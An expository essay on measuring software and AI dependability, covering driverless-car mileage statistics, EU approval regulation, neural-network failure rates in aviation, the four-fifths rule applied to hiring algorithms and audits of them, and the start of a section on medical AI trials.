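Littlewood and Strigini thought this unsatisfactory, since careful work is not evidence for any particular failure rate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that engineers still had little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked. Users of IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, could not even agree on what dependability a developer could claim after following it. By then, some people were citing the 1993 argument to defend the aviation approach, saying that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in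 a billion, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that leaving out the number doesn't remove the uncertainty. They seem right, though it is less clear what a regulator should do with a calculation that gives only limited grounds for confidence.

British nuclear regulators took the more practical approach of limiting how much anyone could rely on a program. Under guidelines from the early 1990s, a safety analyst could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built. Testers can check a claim of that failure rate with about 30,000 simulated emergencies. Any further protection the plant needed had to come from separate equipment. But pressure to claim greater reliability continued. By 2011, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had a target of one failure in a billion demands,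 a hundred times stricter than the target for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

### 275 million miles

Fatal road accidents are much more common than air disasters, so developers of driverless cars might hope to measure safety directly. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far the cars would have to drive to do this. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 32,719 deaths and 2.3 million reported injuries on their roads. That is 1.09 deaths and 77 injuries per 100 million miles.

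To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more often than this, a developer needs

$$\frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the RAND study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. The most that any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles.

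The 275-million-mile test is the shortest possible, and it allows no deaths. A car as safe as a human driver would be expected to have three fatal accidents in that distance, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car would need a death rate about one-thirteenth of the human one. Allowing some deaths makes the test fairer but lengthens it, to 435 million miles with one death and 711 million with three. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

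The same formula gives the most that a developer can claim from any record without a death:

| Miles without a death | Highest death rate still compatible, per 100 million miles | Multiple of the US human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 230 | 211 |
| 10 million | 30 | 27 |
| 100 million | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 275 million | 1.09 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineers' mailing-list discussion, questioned the century-long timescales in December 2025, asking why RAND had assumed a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million miles in under six months.

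The objection's arithmetic is correct and makes the old timescales look dated. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to launching the product, which would expose the public to whatever risk the test was supposed to rule out. If a person sits behind the wheel ready to take over, the miles also measure the combined safety of car and driver, which may be quite different from the safety of the car alone.

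### What an update does to the count

In the same discussion, Strigini (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) defended RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven. Its main condition, he pointed out, is that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, but driverless cars change often.

Suppose a company has 3,000 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, and updates the software every six weeks. In a year the fleet covers 156 million miles. If nobody dies and the company pools all those miles, it can claim a death rate below 1.9 per 100 million miles. But each version has driven only 18 million miles. Using only the latest version's miles, the company can claim only that the rate is below 16.6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 15 times the human rate.

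Restarting the mileage count from zero is too harsh for most updates. A change to the screen in the back seat probably has no effect on braking. Keeping every old mile is too generous, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do. They also cite evidence that in some large systems reliability eventually stops improving, because another fix is as likely to do harm as good. So the company needs a separate argument about how much each update could have changed, and the old mileage counts as evidence only as far as that argument holds. The argument is especially hard to make for a retrained neural network, since training can change how the car responds to scenes the engineers never meant to affect.

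### Risk compared with a human driver

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully driverless vehicles. They apply to vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and to cars that park themselves. A manufacturer must declare that its vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, submit its acceptance criteria, and demonstrate that the vehicle meets them. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as overall risk that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations.

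That comparison is more careful than one with a national average. A shuttle that drives slowly around a town centre will look very safe against an average that includes motorway driving at night. However, a narrower comparison leaves fewer human accidents to count, so the human accident rate becomes less certain. The definition also specifies no confidence level, and the amount of driving a manufacturer needs depends heavily on the level it chooses.

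The unit also matters, because a limit per hour is much stricter per mile for a lorry on a motorway than for a taxi in traffic. Suppose a manufacturer adopted a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. To demonstrate compliance, it would need 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles an hour. At that speed the limit is equivalent to 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the US rate for human drivers. At 60 miles an hour it is equivalent to 0.17.

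EU law has also limited how quickly manufacturers could gather evidence, by capping registrations under its small-series scheme at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Even if a manufacturer registered all 1,500 every January and each vehicle covered 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would need more than two years to reach 275 million miles.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which the European Commission adopted in March 2026, began to lift this cap, starting with automated valet parking. It relies on set scenarios to test these systems. Testers take the smallest object the car can detect and place it behind a curve, at the foot of a ramp or in the middle of a parking space, and the car must stop for it. The approval authority decides what counts as a pass. Parking is a sensible place to start, because the speed limit is 30 km/h and an engineer can list most of what happens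 in a car park. The Commission is also aligning its definitions with the United Nations framework for automated vehicles, which it describes as still evolving.

Besides approval tests, the EU rules require manufacturers to report on safety in service. They also provide for an identification number for software relevant to the approval. An authority can use these numbers to match accidents and mileage to software versions, which it must do before deciding how much mileage from earlier versions still counts.

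### A failure rate for a neural network

Aircraft engineers had declined to give software a failure rate, but they began to reconsider when they wanted to use machine learning. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, reported that the US and European committees writing a standard for AI in aviation could not agree on whether a learned model has a failure rate. The EU's aviation safety agency accepted that it does but rejected the idea for ordinary software, and Pai thought these positions contradicted each other.

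Two years later, Pai (2025) proposed a method in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. It starts from the fact that a trained network which no longer learns always gives the same answer for the same image, so its errors depend on which images the camera happens to take. If those images arrive with stable frequencies, the share of wrong answers is a probability, and engineers can treat it as a failure rate. Butler and Finelli had said much the same of ordinary programs, but neural networks, unlike those programs, make mistakes often enough for a tester to count them.

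Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera feeds images to a network that looks for signs. The method works downwards from the aircraft to the network:

1. Classify the failure. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as minor. The limit for a minor failure is one in 1,000 flight hours.
2. Divide up the allowance. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the faults that could lead to the failure, and give each part a share. Pai takes his figures from an earlier study, which gave sign detection 4 failures in 10,000 flights and then halved this, on the assumption of two signs per four-hour flight.
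3. Define failure for the component. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images. The component confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so seven misses mean a failure.
4. Work back to a single image. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $m$, independently of the others, the chance of seven or more misses is $\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}m^i(1-m)^{12-i}$. This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when $m$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.
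5. Choose the size of the test. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. Pai allows an error of 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it. This takes 26,393 independent images.

So the network is allowed to miss the sign in one image out of ten, even though the component is allowed to overlook only one sign in 5,000. The vote among 12 images makes up the difference, but only if the misses are independent.

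Pai acknowledges that the misses are not independent. All 12 images come from one camera approaching one sign, so glare that hides the sign in the first image will probably hide it in the second. In the worst case, the network would miss the sign in either all 12 images or none. It would still meet the requirement of 0.1 misses per image, but the component would overlook one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

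Pai answers that he assumes independence only to set the requirements. Developers must check the finished component without that assumption, by testing it on realistic sequences against every requirement, including the overall limit. This is reasonable, but it means that most of the evidence must come from the final check. By the zero-failure bound, a developer would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a missed warning. The 26,393 images could come from as few as 2,200 approaches, so they cannot replace that test.

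Testing fifteen thousand approaches is feasible because the failure is minor. The FAA doesn't require a numerical analysis for minor failures on large airliners anyway. For a catastrophic failure, the same check would again take billions of hours. Pai also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in view looks like a "No Entry" sign, and that the images in service keep resembling those in the test. He leaves out false alarms, which he says makes the present requirements too optimistic.

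For the most dangerous failures, researchers have returned to structured argument. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras and neural networks to steer an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. It breaks the safety case into three claims: the engineers have specified the right behaviour, the system does what they specified, and nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy.

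### Evidence other than test hours

Nobody has to rely on testing alone. An engineer who knows how a system works, and how similar ones have performed, starts with more than ignorance, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to count that knowledge. In one simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior knowledge is worth $b$ hours of clean running, and the chance of surviving another $t$ hours after a clean test of $t_0$ hours is

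$$\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}$$

If the engineer tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, $b$ has to be 999,000. The test then provides one-thousandth of the confidence, and the engineer must have had the rest beforehand. A good track record provides far less than that. If a company has built ten systems and all ten met their targets, similar reasoning gives the eleventh an 11/12 (92%) chance of meeting its target. Bayesian methods are still useful, mainly because they force people to state how much they are assuming. A car company that counts miles from older software is implicitly making a Bayesian argument.

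Developers of driverless cars can also use less serious accidents as evidence. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show an injury rate no worse than the human one. With 125 million miles, it could measure a rate near the human one to within 20%. Injury counts are probably the best evidence a developer can get early on, and they measure injury risk directly. Using them to judge the risk of death assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of accidents as human drivers. Suppose a car cuts injuries by 80% by avoiding most low-speed collisions, but occasionally fails to detect a stationary lorry at full speed. If it caused one death for every 14 injuries instead of one for every 70, it would kill as many people per mile as human drivers do.

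Redundancy helps less than multiplying the failure rates suggests, even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but the actual rate is once in 10,000. Neural networks trained on similar images may well share hard cases too.

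A simpler backup is more promising than a second network. Fenn and colleagues describe designs in which a simple, checkable monitor watches the output of a complex component and cuts it off if it looks wrong. The monitor can then meet the level A requirements while the network meets only level C. This lower requirement helps because they know of no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components. But the monitor is difficult to build. It can easily reject an impossible speed, but to detect that a network has missed a sign, it would have to find the sign itself.

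The remaining option is monitoring in service, which works well when failures are common enough to notice but rare enough to tolerate. If driverless cars killed people at five times the human rate, a fleet covering 625 million miles a year would have five or six deaths in its first two months, compared with about one for human drivers, and a regulator could act. Monitoring gives much less warning for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a type of failure occurring at the one-in-a-billion limit has about a 10% chance of happening over 30 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. If the true rate were ten times the limit, the airlines would probably see one crash or none in that time.

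Regulators can reduce the harm from learning this way by letting a fleet grow in stages. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems might begin service under looser requirements, provided that everyone treated this as a political decision about acceptable risk. Their even-odds result suggests a cautious pace, in which no stage covers more miles than all the earlier ones combined. Staging protects people only if a new fault reaches a few cars first, so a company loses that protection if it sends an update to every car at once.

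## 2015 to 2026: the four-fifths rule applied to hiring algorithms

Makers of hiring software have plenty of data, unlike developers of driverless cars, who struggle to measure safety because the worst accidents are rare. A program that screens applicants for a large company can make thousands of decisions a month, and anyone with the records can calculate how often it selects each group. Computer scientists who wanted to check such programs for discrimination found a formula and a threshold in the federal guidelines of 1978.

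### A guideline becomes a definition

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the four-fifths rule into a formal definition for machine learning. (Disparate impact is the courts' name for what the guidelines call adverse impact.) Under their definition, a set of decisions has disparate impact if

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{minority group})}{\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{majority group})} \le 0.8$$

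"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" (2015) acknowledges that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, and that its definition of disparate impact ignores statistical significance.

"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" (2015) proposes a way to test for disparate impact without seeing the algorithm, which a vendor may prefer to keep secret. A program that never receives an applicant's race can still select by race if the other data reveal it. The test is to try to predict each person's group from those other data. If nobody can do this well, no program that uses only those data can treat the groups very differently.

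They measure the prediction by its balanced error rate, which is the average of two figures: the share of majority applicants wrongly assigned to the minority, and the share of minority applicants wrongly assigned to the majority. Tossing a coin gives 50%. If a program selects a share $\beta$ of minority applicants, they prove that it can fail the four-fifths test only if someone can predict group membership with a balanced error rate of at most

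$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

If a program selects 40% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants, the ratio is exactly 0.80. Guessing that everyone selected belongs to the majority and everyone rejected belongs to the minority would be wrong for 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, so the balanced error rate is 45%, as the formula predicts. A larger gap between the selection rates would make the guess more accurate. If the best possible predictor of group membership has a balanced error rate above 45%, no program that selects 40% of the minority can fail the four-fifths rule.

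The guarantee is much harder to obtain for selective jobs. If a program selects only 4% of minority applicants, the critical error rate is 49.5%, and an auditor would need thousands of applicants in each group to distinguish that from the 50% expected from random guessing.

Feldman and colleagues also propose a repair, which alters the applicants' data until the groups look alike. In its full form, each person keeps their rank within their own group but is given the value for that rank in a distribution shared by both groups. An American employer who repaired test scores this way would probably break the law, because in 1991 Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race.

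### What the definition dropped

The ratio then spread through fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate measures of bias for developers. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, surveyed seven toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending. Aequitas also applied it to other measures, such as false positive rates. Its users were told that an audit "will pass" if a group's figure was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. The hiring company pymetrics, in its toolkit Audit-AI, wrongly described four-fifths as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

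By their count, developers had downloaded the toolkits more than 600,000 times. That figure overstates how widely the 80% threshold spread, since well over half the downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the one toolkit that suggested no threshold. However, one data scientist who could not find a threshold in Fairlearn looked in IBM's toolkit and used 80%.

Watkins and colleagues trace how the rule's wording changed on its way from the guidelines to the formula:

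1. A low ratio "will generally be regarded" by federal agencies as evidence of adverse impact. In the formula, it defines disparate impact.
2. The guidelines concern selection for jobs. The formula covers any favourable outcome, such as getting a loan or bail.
3. The guidelines compare groups by race, sex and ethnicity. The formula accepts any division of people into two groups.
4. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. The formula compares the minority with the majority.

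The last change can reverse the test's result. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to a firm, which hires 20% of the men and 30% of the women. Under the guidelines, the men's ratio is 0.67, which is evidence of adverse impact against men. Under the formula, women are the minority and their ratio is 1.5, so the firm passes. Some toolkits avoid this problem by flagging any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.25.

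Their main objection concerns the legal steps around the ratio. To bring a case, a plaintiff must first choose a population for comparison. In a dispute about women firefighters in Brooklyn, the right population might be the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. The plaintiff must then pick a suitable significance test, and two respectable tests can disagree. The plaintiff must also trace the gap to a particular practice. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary to the business, and both sides may argue over whether a less discriminatory one would work. An employer that adopts an alternative has to assess that one as well.

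A toolkit does none of this. It treats whatever rows are in the data file as the relevant population and returns a ratio. The harm depends on how the developer uses that ratio. Investigating the cause of a 0.75 is much as the agencies intended, but a developer who concludes from a 0.85 that the product is legal has misunderstood the test.

### Building a model to pass

Employers in 1978 applied the ratio to decisions they had already made, but developers can adjust a model to meet it in advance. Raghavan and Kim describe two ways to do this. In the first, the developer sets the training program to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least four-fifths. In the second, which hiring vendors often use, the developer trains a model, tests it, removes the data that contribute most to any gap, and repeats these steps until the model passes.

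A pass is weaker evidence when a developer has tested several models. Suppose a developer tests models on 500 men and 500 women, and every model would in the long run select 40% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.75. Each model has about a 23% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries ten and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 93%. Models tested on the same people share some of their errors, so the real chance would be lower, but the developer should still check the model that passed on new data.

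The developer also chooses the test data. A court examines the people who actually applied, whereas a developer has to guess who will apply. A model that passes on data from New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Raghavan and Kim point out that developers can also manipulate the test through their choice of data. A developer worried about one group's selection rate can add well-qualified members of that group to the test data, which improves the ratio without changing the model. If the test also requires statistical significance, the developer can use a small data set, where a disparity is less likely to be significant. A regulator can't easily prevent this by supplying standard data, because a model that scores video interviews needs videos and one that scores questionnaires needs answers to the specific questions it scores.

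Most hiring programs produce scores, and the ratio depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and women's average is half a standard deviation lower. With a low cutoff that 84% of men pass, 69% of women pass, and the ratio is 0.82. With a high cutoff that 16% of men pass, only 7% of women do, and the ratio is 0.42. An employer could use the low cutoff for the official test and then interview only the highest scorers.

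For some tools, it isn't clear who the applicants are. If a program searches a networking site and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied. The developer could treat everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with suitable qualifications as applicants, and might get a different ratio with each choice.

A model that selects people at random passes the four-fifths rule in the long run, because the ratio does not measure whether the model picks good workers. Developers can measure how well it picks them before release, since their training data usually include past employees' performance. Raghavan and Kim would therefore add three measurements to any audit: the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and whether the same score predicts the same performance in every group. They also argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later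 lawsuits, because that protection would give the firm more reason to manipulate the audit.

### The case for a crude screen

Raghavan and Kim nevertheless want to keep the comparison of selection rates, partly because more sophisticated measures depend on records that may be biased. If a company's managers have always given women lower performance ratings than they deserved, a model trained on those ratings will score women too low. It will still do well on a test of accuracy, because its scores match the ratings. A comparison of selection rates does not use the ratings, so it can still show that the model selects women at a lower rate than men.

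The four-fifths rule also works when performance data don't exist. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so an outsider can't measure the model's accuracy for them. Calculating selection rates requires only a list of applicants, their groups and who was selected.

Finally, having to explain a low ratio gives developers a reason to look for alternative models. Researchers have found that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ a lot in how they treat different groups, and a developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose among them.

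The argument for a crude ratio depends on someone investigating the cases it flags and on some way of catching the cases it misses. Doctors similarly accept some false alarms from cheap screening tests because a better test follows. The agencies behind the 1978 guidelines had both safeguards, at least on paper, through validation and the exceptions to the rule, but a toolkit that simply awards a "pass" has neither.

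### New York City's audits

New York City used the ratio without a threshold. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants.

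The auditor reports selection rates and adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. In the bell-curve example, with equal numbers of men and women, the reported ratio is 0.67 even if the employer interviews only the top scorers, for whom the ratio is much lower.

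New York City sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 complies with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the figure. The figure might help somebody sue under another law, and Raghavan and Kim note that the audit does not block such a lawsuit. Without a pass mark, developers have less reason to aim at one number, but the law's effect depends on employers publishing their results and on other people using them.

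For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software because it only advised a human. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from violations, so the study calls the result "null compliance". The published ratios are also a poor guide to the unpublished ones, because employers with bad results have the most reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them.

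In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a program if they don't know it rejected them. City officials checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

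### Four million applications

The best evidence about a hiring algorithm in actual use comes from a study of a vendor's records. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through the vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

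Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average it did not recommend 42% of applications, and an employer with more than 2,000 applications for a position was unlikely to look at the ones not recommended.

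Bommasani and colleagues counted a group as suffering adverse impact if its selection rate was less than 80% of the most-selected group's and the gap between the two rates was statistically significant ($z$, the gap divided by its standard error, of at least 1.96). Requiring significance removes many of the false alarms that small numbers cause. They also left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. Because they tested hundreds of positions, some would still appear significant by chance, so their main results use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

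When they pooled all the applications, every group passed. When they tested each position separately, many positions failed:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Positions failing | Positions failing after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
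| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The failing positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

Even the pooled result passes only because the threshold is 0.80. With hundreds of thousands of applications, the gap between Black and white applicants has a $z$-score of around 40, so chance can't explain it. The old guidelines let an employer treat a ratio of 0.90 as minor in most cases, but a court that relied on statistical significance might not.

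Pooling can hide a gap because disparities in different jobs cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, and so recommends both sexes equally often overall. Pooling can also hide a gap that runs the same way in every job:

| | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
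| Job A | 100 | 80 (80%) | 900 | 540 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 1,000 | 570 (57%) | 1.30 |

Black applicants do worse in both jobs but better overall, because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get. The guidelines avoid this problem by requiring a separate calculation for each job. A vendor that serves 156 employers can easily overlook that requirement, and earlier research by pymetrics staff had reported only the pooled figures. New York's guidance seems to encourage the same mistake, because in its worked example an auditor combines a vendor's data from several employers into one set of ratios.

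Researchers paid by pymetrics had earlier examined seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact in use. They can't establish why from their data, but a plausible explanation, based on Raghavan and Kim's warning, is that the people in the test data differed from the people who later applied.

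About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the study probably misses some failing positions. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States and more than half gave no country, so the study applies an American standard to many people whom American law doesn't cover. Employers would need to justify failing positions, and some might be able to, but the study has no data on how well the applicants would have done the job. Results could be better or worse for other vendors, especially those whose software reads CVs instead of scoring games.

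The study also found a harm that the four-fifths rule was never meant to measure: a vendor could treat every racial group equally and still reject the same individuals everywhere. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company, so someone rejected by one employer did not necessarily get a fresh chance with the next. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

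### The federal government withdraws

The US government was abandoning the guidelines while researchers were finding better ways to apply them to algorithms. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to deprioritize enforcing it. In September, the EEOC decided to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, leaving the workers who had filed them to sue on their own.

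The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion on the guidelines. According to OPM, the government's personnel office, the opinion concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage "race-conscious decision-making". OPM removed the guidelines on 31 July and opened the removal to public comment for 60 days. The removal covers only the government's own hiring, and federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. In August, the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, also cut back its use of disparate impact, according to *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026).

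Private employers are waiting for the EEOC, which plans to repeal the guidelines in two parts, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. One part covers the interpretive guidance, including the four-fifths rule and the advice on validation. The agency scheduled that final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The other part covers the record-keeping requirements and needs a separate proposal and public comment. In October, Law360 reported that the repeal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule had appeared by 6 December 2026, so the guidelines were still in the EEOC's regulations.

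The process has been untidy. On 24 June, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork extended its approval of the record-keeping requirements to June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. Soon afterwards, the EEOC announced that it planned to repeal them.

### The guidelines and the statute

The agencies that issued the guidelines can withdraw them. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. A worker can still sue over a practice that causes a disparate impact, and the employer must still justify the practice.

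Repeal may hurt employers more than plaintiffs. Courts never required plaintiffs to use the four-fifths ratio, so plaintiffs can keep using significance tests. Employers would lose the official description of validation methods that courts have long accepted as a way to prove business necessity. Ogletree Deakins considers it an open question whether judges will keep relying on those methods after a repeal, and advises employers to keep their validation records.

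Large employers that use algorithms would also lose an official threshold if the guidelines disappeared. With 10,000 applicants in each group, even a gap between selection rates of 50% and 48% is statistically significant. Under the guidelines, the agencies will usually ignore that gap because the ratio of the two rates is 0.96, which is above four-fifths. Without the guidelines, the employer would have to persuade a court that the gap is too small to matter.

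### The constitutional dispute

The argument against disparate-impact law starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which allows the government to treat people differently by race only in very narrow circumstances. Critics say that if employers face a lawsuit whenever their hiring numbers show a racial disparity, they will take race into account to reduce it. The government would then be pressing employers to make race-based decisions that it generally may not make itself.

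*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a promotion exam that the city of New Haven gave its firefighters. Based on the results, no Black candidate would have been promoted. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that the city had discriminated by race because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost the lawsuit it feared. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) observes that the city could not have minimised both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact law is itself constitutional, though Justice Scalia warned that it would have to one day.

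Defenders reply that the law requires employers to justify a gap, not to produce equal results. An employer may keep a valid test however low the ratio is. An employer without a valid test can respond without classifying anyone by race. Duke Power, for instance, could comply by dropping a diploma requirement that had little to do with the work, a change that also helped white applicants without diplomas. In 2015, the Supreme Court also accepted disparate-impact claims under housing law, while warning against using them to impose racial quotas.

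The critics' argument seems stronger against a developer who trains a model to reach 0.80 than against an employer who measures the ratio afterwards and drops a useless requirement. The developer uses information about race to choose the model, even if the finished model never receives anyone's race, and legal scholars disagree about whether that is lawful. The employer is in a much safer legal position. A fixed threshold makes the critics' worry more realistic, because an employer just below it can pass by changing a few decisions.

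The EEOC has also made it riskier to respond to a low ratio with race-conscious measures. In July 2026, it withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. That guidance had given employers the basis for a "good faith" defence (Djuric, 2026, *US federal*). The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, so employers now have to satisfy both judges who apply disparate-impact law and an administration that regards it as unconstitutional.

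### State law

States and cities have their own discrimination laws, which federal agencies can't repeal. Before the federal withdrawal, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) listed Illinois and California among the states with disparate-impact laws broader than the federal ones.

California's employment regulations adopt the 1978 guidelines by reference, so the four-fifths ratio is part of state law whatever the EEOC does. Since October 2025, the regulations have also explicitly covered automated hiring systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias and what it did about the results. California employers therefore have a practical reason to calculate the ratio, preferably for each position and with a significance test.

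Illinois, by contrast, amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to forbid employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The amendment contains no threshold, so the ratio is just one possible piece of evidence. New York City's law is the only one of the three that requires employers to publish the ratio, but it doesn't require them to act on it.

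## 2018 to 2026: non-inferiority margins applied to medical AI

Imaging is the best fit for non-inferiority tests of AI because investigators can compare software that reads scans with the doctors it might replace, and check later which readings were correct. In breast screening, staff learn about many of the cancers they missed when women return with symptoms or the tumour shows up at the next appointment, whereas employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

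In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, with no specialist checking the answer. Its developer had to meet targets set in advance instead of matching doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, the program identified 87.2% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). Both figures met the targets, but a hospital can't tell from them whether the program is as good as its own doctors.

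### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, the X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. In a trial called MASAI, investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program estimated the risk in each mammogram. One or two radiologists then read it, depending on that estimate, and the program helped them look for tumours. Sánchez reports that this cut the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

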